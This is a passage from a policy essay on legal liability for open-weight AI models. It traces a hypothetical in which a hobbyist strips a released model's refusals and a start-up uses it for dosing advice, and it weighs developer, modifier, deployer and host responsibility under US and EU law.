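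Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The new state laws on frontier models, meaning the most powerful ones, would do little for this customer. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 37 times Alder's total, and has no exemption for open weights. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 1, 2027. A similar Illinois law starts that day and requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

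These laws require an open-weight developer to plan for disasters before release and report them afterwards. One person's liver injury is far smaller than the harms they cover. California and New York also leave enforcement to state officials, so she couldn't sue under either law.

### Developers, modifiers, deployers or hosts

The case for holding the developer responsible starts with the fact that nobody can undo a release. On this view, everyone else's decisions depend on the developer's decision to release the model, and the developer is usually the company best able to pay for testing. California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from most modified versions. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and one of Casper's co-authors, supported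 the bill.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill, arguing that developers can't predict every use of their models. GitHub and Hugging Face told California's legislators that the law should deal directly with people who modify and deploy AI. That approach works well in the dosing case, since Cedar chose the use and had the customers, but badly when the user is malicious. If a criminal runs the hobbyist's model at home to plan an attack, there's no deployer to sue, and the criminal may have no money.

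Others, including Alan Woodward, Catherine Flick and David Thiel, want hosts to do more, though none was proposing a particular liability rule. A host can't test every upload, but it can act once someone sends it evidence, so it seems fair to hold it responsible after a specific warning. Making hosts liable for everything would give them the same reason to delete too much that California's rule for hosts gives them.

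These positions conflict less when each party answers for its own decision. Cedar would answer for selling untested medical advice, the hobbyist for removing the refusals, the host for ignoring a warning and Alder for releasing a model without reasonable tests. If the law allowed it, the customer could still recover her full damages from one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost.

### Should keeping control bring liability?

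European product law partly follows the intuition that whoever can prevent a harm should pay for failing to. A product stays within its manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates, and the manufacturer can't excuse a later defect if it controlled the cause. This clearly covers closed models, which their developers can update. An open-weight developer can't update other people's copies, so it can reasonably argue that its control has ended.

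A developer could reduce its liability by giving up control. Suppose Alder releases one model under Apache 2.0 and doesn't monitor how it is used. It releases another with identity checks, a use policy and agreements that let it cut off careless inference providers. The second release is probably safer, but it gives a plaintiff's lawyer far more grounds for arguing that Alder is liable, because Alder knows who its users are, has reserved the power to stop them and may have received complaints.

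Under the European Directive, a company can also be liable as a manufacturer if it authorises someone else to put its name on a product in a way that presents the company as the maker. Meta's naming rule could expose it to this liability, because a model called Llama might look like Meta's own. Meta could lower this risk by dropping the rule, but users would find it harder to trace the model.

The objection is strong against a rule that considers only control after release, but weaker if courts also consider the release itself, when every developer has complete control. Alder shouldn't be able to publish dangerous weights without testing them and then use its inability to recall them as a defense. It also shouldn't be worse off for having checked identities or passed on a warning. The Commission's exemption gets part of this right, because developers can impose proportionate safety terms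 without losing it. California's rule for licensees is less helpful, because it requires a developer to act on violations it knows about but not to look for them.

Alder's decision to release the model is also hard to judge, because it may have made no difference to the customer if the hobbyist could have stripped a similar Qwen model instead. Every developer can make this argument, and it gets stronger as more good models become available. It's more convincing for an ordinary model than for the first open model with some dangerous new ability.

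### What could reduce the gaps

Staged release would have let Alder offer the model to a small group, or through an API, before publishing the weights. Alder might then have noticed people asking about doses. But it wouldn't necessarily have learned what a hobbyist would do later with the full file, and anyone planning misuse could have waited for the weights. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to release a model partially, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's server or encrypting the weights. Current encryption methods are practical for models with tens of millions of weights, while Alder's has 30 billion.

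*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring original developers to monitor modifications, block large ones and refuse access to downstream developers with a bad record. The original developer could do this only if people trained the model through its API.

Provenance records, which show where a model came from and how people changed it, are more practical. With them, Cedar would have known it was using a stripped version, and a court could more easily decide who introduced the defect. But a dishonest modifier can leave out the record. Hidden marks in the weights could help, though developers still struggle to make them both unobtrusive and hard to remove. Cedar could at least record the exact file it ran and its hash, which takes little effort, and a regulator could require every medical app to do the same.

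Incident reporting should start with deployers for the same reason. Alder can't report an injury it never hears about, while Cedar will probably get a complaint. If Cedar had to report the injury to a regulator, the regulator could warn Alder, the host and other companies using the same file. The next start-up might then choose a different model.

Insurance could ensure that the customer gets paid. An insurer could ask Cedar for test results and provenance records before setting a price. Insuring Alder would be harder, because neither Alder nor the insurer knows how many copies exist or what people do with them. The hobbyist almost certainly wouldn't buy a policy. Compulsory cover therefore makes most sense for companies that sell AI for risky uses such as medicine. If Cedar is uninsured and goes bankrupt, the Directive allows EU countries to compensate the customer from a national fund,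 but doesn't require them to set one up.
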